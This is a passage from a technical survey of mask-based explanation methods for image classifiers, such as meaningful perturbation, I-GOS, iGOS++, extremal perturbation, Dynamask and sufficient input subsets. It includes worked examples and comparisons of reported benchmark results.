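All these methods can choose their masks before the first model call, so the calls are easy to run in parallel. However, many of the calls test regions that earlier scores have already shown to be irrelevant.

The causal-responsibility search of Hana Chockler and colleagues starts with a few large regions and divides those that matter into smaller ones. It uses a definition of *responsibility* from the theory of causation. A region has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be hidden before hiding that region changes the network's answer. If hiding the region never changes the answer, its responsibility is zero.

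When either A or B is enough, hiding A changes the answer only once B is hidden, so each has a responsibility of ½. When the classifier needs both, each has a responsibility of 1. Responsibility therefore distinguishes these two cases, which receive identical scores from RISE's differences, the Sobol indices and the Shapley values. It requires a definite answer, such as "sheep" or "not sheep", so for the classifier in which A and B each add 0.4, the result depends on the threshold. Finding k exactly can take very many model calls, and a search that discards a large region too early will miss anything important inside it.

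*Greedy selection* instead builds up a visible set one region at a time. Gu and colleagues trace its use for attribution to LIMA, a 2024 method that repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most. With n regions, it scores n candidates in the first step, n − 1 in the second, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2, or 2,080 for 64 regions. The number of model calls doubles if the score also depends on the model's output with the candidate set hidden. VPS later extended the search to object detection, and EAGLE extended it to vision-language models, which can answer questions about images in text. PhaseWin, from 2026, reduces the computation by not rescoring every remaining region after each step.

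A greedy search can go wrong at the first step. If the classifier needs both A and B, neither raises the score alone, so the search may well begin with C or D. If either sheep is enough, the search picks one, and adding the other then raises the score no more than adding an empty cell.

### Starting from a better set of regions

Gu and colleagues try to fix the first few steps. They divide each picture into about 64 regions and offer two ways to find a good starting set. CoPAIR merges the regions into about 16 larger groups, scores each group alone, and then tests pairs of the highest-scoring groups. Testing pairs solves the problem of the two sheep that matter only together, but a large group may also contain background.

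The other method, TRACE, looks for the best set of exactly k small regions. For k = 8 there are about 4.4 billion such sets, so it samples them:

1. Give all 64 regions equal weight and draw 32 random sets of eight.
2. Run the network with only the regions in each set visible, and keep the seven sets with the highest scores.
3. Increase the weights of regions that are common in those seven sets and reduce the others.
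4. Repeat until there have been five rounds, and return the best set seen in any of them.

This takes at most 160 model calls. The set is an approximate preservation mask, and it can also serve as the start of a greedy search that ranks all the regions. The results for correctly classified photographs were:

| Method | ResNet-101 insertion | ResNet-101 deletion | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
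| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.704 | 0.075 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 | 0.072 |

The large improvement came from replacing RISE with greedy search. A better starting point usually raised the insertion score a little further and reduced the number of model calls from about 4,100 to between 3,400 and 3,700, but it made the deletion score worse in every case. This is a natural result of choosing regions by how well they work when shown alone. The insertion score measures almost the same thing, so a search that chooses regions this way should score well on insertion whether or not the network relies on those regions in the intact picture.

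It's also unclear how much TRACE gains from updating its weights. In a test on 100 photographs, the best of 32 random sets had an insertion score of 0.846, and five rounds of eight sets reached 0.841. The full version with 160 sets reached 0.872, but Gu and colleagues did not compare it with the best of 160 random sets. The chosen regions also vary. The first eight regions of a ten-region set overlapped by only 46% on average with the set found for k = 8. Either many different sets work about equally well, as expected when evidence is redundant, or the search often stops at a mediocre set.

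For vision-language models, the score is the probability of the answer's first token. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Starting greedy search from a TRACE set barely changed its insertion scores, which rose from 0.931 to 0.935 for Qwen and from 0.915 to 0.917 for LLaVA.

For questions that the models had answered wrongly in RePOPE, a version of the benchmark with corrected labels, TRACE searched for ten regions that, shown alone, would lead the model to the right answer. A single set corrected 255 of 270 errors by Qwen and 288 of 300 by LLaVA. Ordinary greedy search corrected more, 268 and 298, but it took over 4,000 model calls instead of about 165, and it could succeed at any point in its ranking rather than with just one set.

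These corrections require someone to know the right answer in advance, because the search maximises its probability, so they can help diagnose an error but not detect one. Showing only ten of 64 regions also hides most of the picture, which could by itself turn a false "yes" into a "no". Gu and colleagues report no correction rate for random sets of the same size, so it is unclear how often the chosen regions contain evidence the model overlooked.

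## Optimised masks: meaningful perturbation

The searches in the previous section score one set of regions and use the result to choose another. Meaningful perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) instead starts from one mask and improves it by gradient descent, adjusting all the mask values together in each of a few hundred small steps. It needs the network's gradients, so it is not a black-box method.

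### Two objectives

For a deletion mask, the program minimises

λ · (sum of 1 − m) + score of the masked picture

and for a preservation mask

λ · (sum of m) − score of the masked picture

The sums run over all the mask values, and λ is a price. In the first objective the program pays for everything it hides, and in the second for everything it shows. With λ = 0.1, the four-cell picture in which either A or B is enough gives these values:

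| Visible cells | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| B, C and D | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| C and D | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| A alone, or B alone | 1.2 | **−0.8** |
| None | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The smallest masks from the first section have the lowest values, shown in bold. Someone who sees only a finished preservation mask could easily conclude that the sheep it leaves out had no effect on the network's output.

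The mask also depends on λ. Hiding the two sheep lowers the score by 0.8, so the deletion mask hides them only if the penalty for doing so is smaller than 0.8, which requires λ below 0.4. A preservation mask shows one sheep for any λ below 0.8. At λ = 0.5 the deletion mask hides nothing, although the classifier hasn't changed. Extremal perturbation, covered in the next section, avoids this by fixing the size of the mask in advance.

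Gradient descent needs mask values that vary continuously. Suppose a partly visible cell affects the score like a cell that is visible part of the time. If a and b are the mask values of A and B, the score is then 0.9 − 0.8·(1 − a)(1 − b). When both sheep are fully visible, dimming either one slightly doesn't change the score, because the other is still there. Both gradients are therefore zero, and since the penalty discourages hiding, the search stays where it started. If the search starts from a = b = 0.5, each gradient is 0.4, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so the search hides both sheep.

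Fong and Vedaldi start with the smallest circle in the centre of the picture that, when blurred, produces 99% of the score drop caused by blurring the whole picture. This avoids the trap because the evidence is already hidden, and the search mostly has to unblur areas that don't need to be hidden. For a preservation mask, the starting values can determine which sheep stays visible.

### Adversarial masks

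A network can respond strangely to images unlike those it was trained on. Attackers exploit this with adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern, often invisible to people, that changes the network's answer. They find the pattern by an optimisation very similar to the search for a mask. That search can therefore produce an *adversarial mask*, which lowers the score by creating a misleading pattern instead of hiding evidence.

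Fong and Vedaldi give two examples of masks that satisfy the optimisation objective but don't show the user where the evidence for the original answer was. For a photograph of a cup, the search produced a mask with intricate swirls along the rim. For another photograph, it left a pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural patterns in the sky. GoogLeNet, the classifier they were explaining, no longer recognised either picture once it was masked.

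The search that produced the sky mask filled hidden areas with a constant colour and used the same penalty weights as the final method, so the penalties alone evidently do not prevent adversarial masks.

### Four remedies and the full method

The first remedy is a coarse mask. The program optimises only 28 × 28 = 784 values, then enlarges the mask to eight times its width and height and blurs it slightly. A full-size mask for a 224 × 224 picture would have 50,176 values, far more than are needed to cover an object and enough to form fine patterns.

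The second is a *total variation* penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi cube each difference, so the penalty is much larger for sharp edges than for gradual ones. An edge that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, while an edge spread over four equal steps adds 4 × (¼)³, or about 0.06.

The third is jitter, which shifts the mask relative to the picture by a random distance of up to three pixels at each step. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixels beneath it loses its effect, while a mask that covers a dog's face still covers most of it.

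The last remedy is the choice of filler. A constant colour or noise can create strong contrasts at the edge of the mask. Blur is less likely to do this, but blurred regions still look unnatural.

With all four, the program minimises

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|³ + average over random shifts of the score of the masked picture

where ∇m stands for the differences between neighbouring values of the coarse mask. The standard settings are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻² and 300 steps of the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. The score is a softmax probability, and the blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. At these prices, hiding 100 of the 784 values costs 0.01, so it pays if the probability falls by more than one percentage point, leaving the smoothness penalty aside. (Anyone who implements the method from the paper should watch the blur formula, which as printed blurs most where m is 1, the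 reverse of the convention for the other two fillers.)

### The 2017 experiments

To test whether the masks were small, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the strongest part of each map, blurred everything inside it and measured the probability again. They looked for the smallest box that lowered the probability by a given amount. The boxes from their masks were smaller on average than those from gradient maps, Grad-CAM, sliding-window occlusion and two other methods, at drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The masks had an advantage because Fong and Vedaldi had optimised them to lower the same network's score with the same blur.

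A second test reduces this worry. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers smoothed the finished masks further, made them on-off, and applied them with blur, a constant colour or noise as the filler. The score fell quickly with all three. A mask that depended on a delicate pattern would probably have stopped working after these changes.

Fong and Vedaldi followed up some individual masks by hand. In a photograph that the network classified as "chocolate sauce", the mask hid a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They covered each in turn and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. After looking at some training photographs in that category, they thought the photographs contained more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of the truck category from 0.717 to 0.850.

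The masks also suggested a general hypothesis, that animals' faces matter more to the classifier than their feet. The researchers took 3,558 photographs from 76 animal categories in which people had marked the eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a 5 × 5 window around each mark. In every category the values were lower around the eyes, so the masks hid the eyes more. Average mask values at the feet were 3.82 times those at the eyes for tigers (25 photographs), but only 1.07 times for bison (22 photographs). The starting circle may have contributed, because it lies in the middle of the picture, where an animal's face is perhaps more likely to be than its feet.

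Adversarial images produced visibly abnormal masks. Fong and Vedaldi trained a second classifier to distinguish clean from adversarial images using only the saliency map for the network's top prediction. After training on 4,000 examples, it was correct on 93.6% of 1,000 others, well ahead of the same classifier trained on other methods' maps. Applying the mask to the adversarial image also restored the network's original top prediction in 40.6% of 5,000 cases. All the adversarial images came from a single kind of attack, so the result doesn't show that the masks would expose attacks designed to evade them.

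The weak result came from the pointing game on about 20,000 COCO photographs:

| Method | All photographs (%) | Difficult photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Occlusion with small blurred discs | 45.4 | 37.5 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 44.5 | 36.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| Optimised mask | 37.5 | 30.6 |
| Always pointing at the centre | 27.9 | 17.9 |

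(Difficult photographs contain at least two kinds of object, and the target covers less than a quarter of the picture.)

Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well, because a deletion mask looks for the smallest decisive part and may reveal a misleading association instead of the object. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because a mask that hides only a dog's face still has its peak inside the box around the dog, and if the network relied on the background, the blurred discs should have pointed there too. More convincingly, they blamed the penalties on size and roughness for the poor maps of very small objects. They took the success of the blurred discs as a sign that the principle was sound and their implementation was at fault.

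### A better direction: I-GOS

Later results support the view that the optimiser was part of the problem. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, kept the deletion objective but changed how the mask is optimised. They noted that the solution without penalties is already known, because hiding the whole image makes the score collapse. Their method, I-GOS, therefore moves the mask roughly towards hiding everything, while the penalties limit hiding where it doesn't help lower the score.

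To find the direction, the program scales the current mask m down in 20 steps and averages the gradients of the score at all of them:

direction = (1/20) · Σ gradient of f(picture masked by (s/20)·m), for s = 1 to 20

This is the integrated gradient of the previous section, computed for the mask and repeated at every step of the search. It removes the trap in the four-cell picture. With everything visible, the ordinary gradient for A is zero, but when the mask is scaled by t, the gradient is 0.8·t·(1 − t), which averages about 0.13 as t goes from 0 to 1. That exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so the program starts to hide both sheep. Because each direction takes 20 backward passes to compute, I-GOS tries several step sizes along it and keeps one that lowers the objective enough. The search usually ends after 10 to 20 steps.

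Qi and colleagues ran both optimisers on the same objective with the same penalties. I-GOS reached a lower value at each of three settings (for example, 0.224 against 0.335), so the 2017 search had stopped at worse solutions. In two of their examples, the 2017 search hid a person instead of a yawl (a sailing boat) and grass instead of an impala.

They also tested which safeguards mattered. I-GOS uses a blurred filler, total variation and, optionally, a coarse mask, and adds random noise to the picture at each of the 20 points. The results are for VGG19 and ImageNet photographs:

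| Method | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| I-GOS without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without the total variation penalty, the deletion score improves slightly while the insertion score drops sharply, as it would for an adversarial mask. Altering the pixels such a mask marks destroys the prediction, but showing only those pixels does not restore it, because they never held the evidence. Judged by deletion scores alone, the penalty would seem harmful. The safeguards matter much less for the 28 × 28 mask, which has little room for fine patterns. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, I-GOS with noise marked the whole of each leg. Without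 noise, it may have lowered the score merely by breaking up the legs.

I-GOS still produced some adversarial masks. Qi and colleagues found that it usually worked badly when the network gave the category a probability below 0.01 or predicted wrongly. They saw the same weakness in the pointing game, where the network often gave the labelled objects very low scores. I-GOS did better than the 2017 method but worse than RISE, which did not seem to be affected by low scores.

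### Deleting and inserting together: iGOS++

If adversarial masks do badly on insertion, the search can optimise insertion as well. *iGOS++* (2020), by Khorram, Lawson and Li, adds the score of the complementary picture, which shows only what the mask hides. In its simplest form the program minimises

score with the region hidden − score with only the region visible + penalties

In the four-cell picture, hiding both sheep gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and hiding A alone gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the best mask hides both. The best mask also hides both when the classifier needs A and B together, whereas a deletion mask would stop after hiding one. This makes the map more complete, but the user can no longer tell the two classifiers apart.

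The full iGOS++ method optimises separate deletion and insertion masks together. It also replaces ordinary total variation with a bilateral version, which penalises jumps in the mask less where the image has an edge. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of this line of work by the group behind it, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% with 7 × 7 masks and from 59% to 72% with finer ones.

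The same group used it on a classifier trained on more than 10,000 images to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some of the maps highlighted characters printed on the image, which have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Grad-CAM's coarse maps had highlighted only the general chest area, so a user who preferred smooth maps would have missed this fault. In 2023 Jiang, Khorram and Li extended the method to object detectors and looked for several different explanations for one detection, which is sensible when the best mask isn't unique. Their code is in the repository *IGOS pp*.

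### Forbidding new features: FGVis

Coarse masks and smoothness penalties also rule out accurate maps of thin or detailed structures such as small blood vessels. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, dropped both. Their method, FGVis, gives every pixel three mask values, one for each colour channel, and prevents adversarial masks by restricting activations inside the network.

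A neuron may respond to the masked picture only if it responded to the original, and no more strongly. If h is the neuron's output and is positive for the original, the rule is

0 ≤ h(masked picture) ≤ h(original picture)

with the signs reversed for negative outputs. The program enforces it after every nonlinear layer except the final classification, by filtering the gradients during optimisation. If no wheel detector responded to the original photograph at some position, no mask can make one respond there.

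Wagner and colleagues demonstrated this on a photograph of an agama lizard. Starting from a fully hidden picture, they searched for a mask that would make VGG16 classify it as a limousine. Without the rule, they found one, and its pattern was so faint that they had to amplify it sevenfold to print it. With the rule, they could no longer find a mask for "limousine" but could still find one for "agama".

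The rule blocks invented features more directly than any penalty on the mask, and it has no setting to tune. But a mask can still destroy a real feature by altering a few well-chosen pixels, as the unprotected I-GOS mask may have done with the spider-like legs. Wagner and colleagues observed that their deletion masks were generally sparser than their preservation masks, because removing evidence takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. Sparser masks are not necessarily better if damaging an object's outline in a few places is enough to stop the network from recognising it.

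In *NeuroMask*, Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) optimise a preservation mask and encourage smoothness by penalising its second derivative, which allows a steady slope but discourages abrupt changes. They judged their maps only by eye, so there is no evidence that this penalty works better than total variation.

### Rate-distortion explanations and CartoonX

A preservation mask that raises the probability of "sheep" from 0.6 to 0.99 counts as excellent under the 2017 objective, although the network's output has changed a great deal. *Rate-distortion explanations*, which Macdonald, Wäldchen and two colleagues proposed in 2019, count that change as an error. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the amount of data kept and the distortion is the damage done by discarding the rest. For a mask, the program minimises

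average of (original score − score of the masked picture)² + λ · (sum of m)

The average runs over random fillers, so a mask cannot succeed just because it works with one particular filler. The four-cell example has the same two solutions as before, since showing either A or B alone leaves the score at 0.9 and the distortion at zero.

CartoonX, by Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, uses the same objective but masks the coefficients of a *wavelet transform* instead of pixels. The transform expresses a picture as a sum of small wave-like patterns of many sizes and positions, and each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. Smooth areas take few coefficients to describe, while edges and texture take many. The mask can therefore show a large, plain surface by keeping a few coefficients, where a pixel mask would have to keep many pixels. The optimisation also removes fine texture that is unnecessary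 for the classification. The result looks like a cartoon of the original, with rough shading and the edges that matter for the classification.

Such a map can show that the classifier needs an animal's outline but not its fur. A pixel mask cannot show this because outline and fur occupy the same place. However, each wavelet covers an area, so removing some and keeping others can create edges that weren't in the original image. Adversarial patterns therefore remain possible in principle.

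### Transformers and vision-language models

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, use a similar squared-error objective for vision transformers and for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Their method, SEAMS, can preserve a category's probability or the network's whole internal summary of the picture. It sets no fixed price per pixel. The program gives each pixel a positive weight u and calculates

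m = α · u / (average of u), cut off at 1

so that the weights compete for a total budget α, which the program also learns and pays for. Most mask values end up close to 0 or 1. The filler combines a blurred copy of the picture with a second copy that the program rotates, swirls and recolours differently at every step. Networks that learn to predict masks, described in a later section, also rely on varied fillers.

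In photographs with many copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS typically marks only one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct, because the rest are unnecessary for the prediction. As in the four-cell result, an unmarked strawberry may matter as much as a marked one. The choice is fairly stable across random runs on one network, whose masks had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but masks from a transformer and a ConvNeXt had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33.

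For the transformer ViT-B/16, they compared SEAMS with older methods in two ways. The first removes the least important pixels first and measures the area under the probability curve, and the second keeps only the top 10% of pixels and fills in the rest from their surroundings. Higher is better in both:

| Method | Least important removed first | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 |
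| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 |
| Extremal perturbation | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 |

SEAMS leads on both tests, as expected, because it optimises what they measure. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues on VGG19, integrated gradients had by far the worst insertion score, yet here they beat iGOS++ when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Rankings from older convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers, or to tests that use another filler. More optimisation did not always help. On 100 photographs, SEAMS scored 79.6 on the second test after 50 steps and 73.1 after 500, because longer runs leave a sparser mask that ranks fewer pixels.

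Trędowicz and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work, but in 2025 Xing and colleagues had already adapted iGOS++ to vision-language models that answer questions about a picture. A classifier has one obvious score to explain, while an answer consists of many words, some of which, such as "of", the model could predict from the sentence alone, without the picture. Xing and colleagues therefore first select the words whose probability depends on the image and then optimise a mask for those words.

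## Masks of fixed size: extremal perturbation

The objective for meaningful perturbation is a weighted sum of the network's score, the mask's area and the mask's roughness. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, pointed out that these quantities have no common unit, so the weights are arbitrary. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They instead fixed the area in advance and allowed only smooth masks, leaving only the score to maximise.

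### The best mask at each size

For a given area a, expressed as a fraction of the picture, the program searches for

m_a = the allowed mask of area a with the highest score

It repeats the search for several areas and finds the smallest one that reaches a chosen threshold:

a* = the smallest a for which the score with m_a ≥ threshold

The mask at a* is the *extremal perturbation*. Fong and colleagues used the logit as the score and set the threshold to the logit for the intact picture. This produces a preservation mask. The same method can also search for a deletion mask, or for a "hybrid" that combines the two objectives, as iGOS++ later did.

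The four-cell picture shows why it helps to search at several sizes. These are the best scores that a mask can reach for the three imaginary classifiers:

| Cells shown | A or B is enough | A and B each add 0.4 | Both A and B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Unlike Shapley values and RISE's differences, the scores distinguish all three classifiers. The masks are less informative. For example, when the classifier needs both sheep, all four one-cell masks are equally bad, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A user should therefore look at the scores for all the sizes as well as the final mask.

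### Keeping the area fixed

A mask of area 50% should ideally have half its values at 1 and half at 0, although gradient descent also passes through values in between. Fong and colleagues enforce this by sorting the mask values from lowest to highest and comparing them with the ideal list:

area penalty = sum of (sorted mask value − ideal value)²

If a mask has the four values 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2 and the target area is 50%, the sorted values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.18. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the same total but a penalty of 1, because every value is halfway between visible and hidden. The penalty pushes the highest values toward 1 and the others toward 0, wherever they are in the picture.

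This penalty still needs a weight, but the weight no longer sets a trade-off. It only has to be large enough to make the mask meet the target almost exactly, and beyond that it should have little effect on which mask is selected. The paper's claim to have removed all tunable settings from the optimisation is somewhat overstated, since someone must still choose the smoothness of the masks, the strength of the blur, the list of areas and the threshold.

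### Smooth masks and the blur pyramid

The obvious way to make a mask smooth is to blur it, but blurring also weakens it. Suppose a row of mask values is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Averaging with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, so no pixel is fully visible any more. Fong and colleagues use a *max-convolution* instead, which takes the largest weighted value in the neighbourhood rather than the sum:

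m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is a coarse mask that the program optimises, and k is a bump with a height of 1 at its centre. With weights of ½, 1 and ½, the same row becomes 0, ½, 1, ½, 0. A value of 1 in the coarse mask stays 1 in the smooth mask, and the smooth mask never changes more steeply than the bump.

A maximum depends on only one of the values it compares, so its gradient would adjust only one coarse mask value at a time. The program therefore uses a *smooth maximum*, a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values:

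smooth max of f = Σ f·exp(f/T) / Σ exp(f/T)

A very small T gives almost the true maximum and a very large T gives the plain average. The published setting is 1/T ≈ 20.

As in the 2017 method, the mask value sets the width of the blur at each pixel. Computing a separate blur for every pixel at every step would be slow, so the program prepares a *pyramid* of increasingly blurred copies in advance and interpolates between them. For example, if the copies have blur widths of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels, a mask value of 0.6 gives a width of 8 pixels, and the program mixes 40% of the 5-pixel copy with 60% of the 10-pixel copy.

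### Settings and results

The standard areas are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture. The search for each area starts with everything visible and takes 1,600 steps, so the full set takes 9,600 steps per picture. The weight on the area penalty starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search.

In the published examples for VGG16, the 5% masks often show a distinctive part, such as the fretboard of a banjo or an elephant's tusk, while masks of around 20% show more of the object. Showing about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine gave a higher score than showing all of it.

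An on-off mask has no highest point, so it cannot take part in the pointing game directly. Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. The hit rates, in percent, are for all the photographs in each test set, and come from the researchers' own reimplementation of every method:

| Network and photographs | Extremal masks | RISE | Grad-CAM | c-MWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
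| VGG16, VOC | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.9 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| VGG16, COCO | 51.5 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 49.7 |
| ResNet50, COCO | 56.5 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 58.5 |

Extremal masks beat RISE in all four rows, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, but Grad-CAM beat extremal masks in three of them with a single backward pass. The argument for extremal masks is therefore their clear definition rather than their accuracy in this test.

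Another check replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. Fong and colleagues ran this check on VGG16 with the hybrid version of extremal masks. The masks changed visibly, but they judged the change only by eye.

They also tested whether the best score rises with the area of the mask. It did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, which they took as a sign that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. This figure covers only areas below a*. If a* is one of the two smallest areas on the standard list, at most one tested area lies below it, so there is nothing to compare. Above a*, the score must eventually fall whenever a partly hidden picture outscores the intact one, as in the porcupine example, because the largest mask shows the whole picture.

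### Would a smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues argue that a single extremal mask describes a family of masks, because any smaller mask leaves the score below the threshold. In practice, this holds only under several conditions.

If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the program reports 20%, although 11% might have been enough. The optimiser may also have missed the best mask at 10%, and the user can't tell whether the search failed or 10% really is too little. The claim covers only smooth masks. If the decisive evidence is a thin line or scattered pixels, a smooth mask has to show much of the surroundings too, and a less restricted mask could be far smaller.

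The result is still useful as an upper limit. The network's score reached the threshold with the mask at a*, so the smallest sufficient area, with this blur as filler, is a* or less.

### Masking channels inside the network

Fong and colleagues also used the area penalty to mask an inner layer of GoogLeNet instead of the image. The layer has 528 *channels*, the feature maps of its learned filters. The mask multiplies each channel by a single value, so a hidden channel becomes zero. The mask needs no smoothing because channels have no spatial order. The search takes 300 steps for each of 21 sizes, from a single channel to all 528. In one example, 25 channels were enough to reach the original score.

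A list of 25 channel numbers means little to a person, so the researchers used *feature inversion*, which searches for an artificial image that produces a given pattern of activity in the layer. They compared the image for all the channels with the image for the selected ones to see which parts of the picture the selection preserved. They also averaged the channel masks over all the photographs in a category to find its most important channel. The two channels they display look specific to their categories, but they do not report a measurement of how often this happens.

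### Dynamask: masks for time series

Dynamask, introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021), applies masks to time series with several variables, such as a hospital patient's hourly measurements. The mask has one value for each variable at each time step. Dynamask uses the same sorted-values penalty as extremal perturbation and also looks for the smallest sufficient area, but it requires the masked prediction to stay close to the original instead of maximising a score. It can also penalise masks that jump between neighbouring time steps.

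Dynamask's main change is to replace a hidden value with a weighted or plain average of the same variable at nearby times. A blood pressure reading, for example, may matter because it is higher than the readings around it, and averaging removes such a peak while keeping the general level. A version for forecasting averages only past values.

The first tests used a simple formula in place of a network, so that the researchers knew which inputs mattered. They measured precision (the share of marked inputs that matter) and recall (the share of important inputs that the map marks), both averaged over different cut-off values. When only a few variables mattered, Dynamask had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.58. Four other methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, had precisions of at least 0.99 but recalls of 0.14 to 0.16.

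This gap probably exaggerates the difference between Dynamask and the other methods. Those methods had near-perfect precision at every cut-off, so they also ranked the important inputs first. Dynamask pushes its values towards 0 or 1, while theirs were more graded, so fewer inputs stayed above a high cut-off with those methods.

A harder test used a trained recurrent network, which reads a series step by step. The data switched between two hidden states, and the state determined which of two variables affected the label. Exactly a third of the inputs mattered. Dynamask marked 32% of all inputs as important, and integrated gradients marked 87%. Dynamask's lead was small (0.93 against 0.91) on the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked.

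Crabbé and van der Schaar also explained a network that predicted deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of 31 measurements. When they replaced the most important values with the patient's average, the network's output changed most for the values Dynamask had chosen, but the prediction rarely reversed.

### Extremal Contours: a single outline

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the allowed masks much further. The mask is the inside of one closed curve, and the program optimises the curve's centre and its distance from the centre in each direction. A sum of K waves describes how that distance varies with the angle. This takes 2K + 3 numbers, or 13 for the standard K = 5, compared with thousands for a typical pixel mask. A straight line from the centre to any point in the region must stay inside it, so the region can't have holes or separate pieces.

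The hybrid objective is that showing only the selected region should preserve the network's internal representation of the image, and hiding that region should destroy the representation. By default, the method reintroduces a penalty on area and adjusts its weight during the search, but users can set a target area instead.

Karimzadeh and colleagues compared their contours with the 2019 masks on 100 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO. The table gives the share of each map's total weight that lies inside the region people marked as the object. DINO is a vision transformer trained without category labels.

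| Network and photographs | Contours | 2019 masks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.652 | 0.538 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.779 | 0.806 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.814 | 0.758 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. A compact outline also agrees easily with a marked object, since most objects are compact. A single curve could not show that a network relied on two distant patches of background.

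The evidence on faithfulness is weak. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing important regions and recording the drop in the prediction. The contours scored 0.050 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 0.091 for the 2019 masks. For DINO, the paper reports 0.045 for the contours in one table and −0.033 in another, with a confidence interval that includes zero. These results do not support the paper's claim of positive faithfulness for DINO.

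Despite having few parameters, the method took 8.6 seconds per picture, compared with 6.1 for the 2019 masks. It also fits elongated objects badly. It can use several contours on one picture, but in one published example four contours failed to cover the important objects.

### Sufficient input subsets

Extremal Contours makes masks smoother and simpler. The opposite approach drops smoothness and lets the mask choose single pixels. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set of features that keeps the score at or above a threshold when average values replace all the others. Their black-box search begins like the one that Zhou and colleagues used on scenes, repeatedly hiding whichever remaining feature lowers the score least. It continues until every feature is hidden, because the score may recover after first falling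 below the threshold. It then restores the features, last hidden first, until the score reaches the threshold.

Dropping any single feature from the subset is guaranteed to take the score below the threshold, but a completely different subset might be smaller.

The program then hides that subset and searches the rest of the input for another, repeating this until what remains no longer reaches the threshold. In the four-cell picture with a threshold of 0.7, this gives two subsets, one for each sheep, if either sheep alone reaches the threshold, and one subset containing both if only the two together reach it. Collecting all the subsets is an advantage over most of the optimised masks described so far, which would show only one of two redundant sheep.

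Carter and colleagues tested the method on 422 networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a DNA sequence. The subsets matched known binding patterns better than those from rival methods, although the search did not favour neighbouring letters. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network relied on short connected strokes, while a simpler network relied on pixels spread over the whole digit. A subset that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other.

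### Overinterpretation

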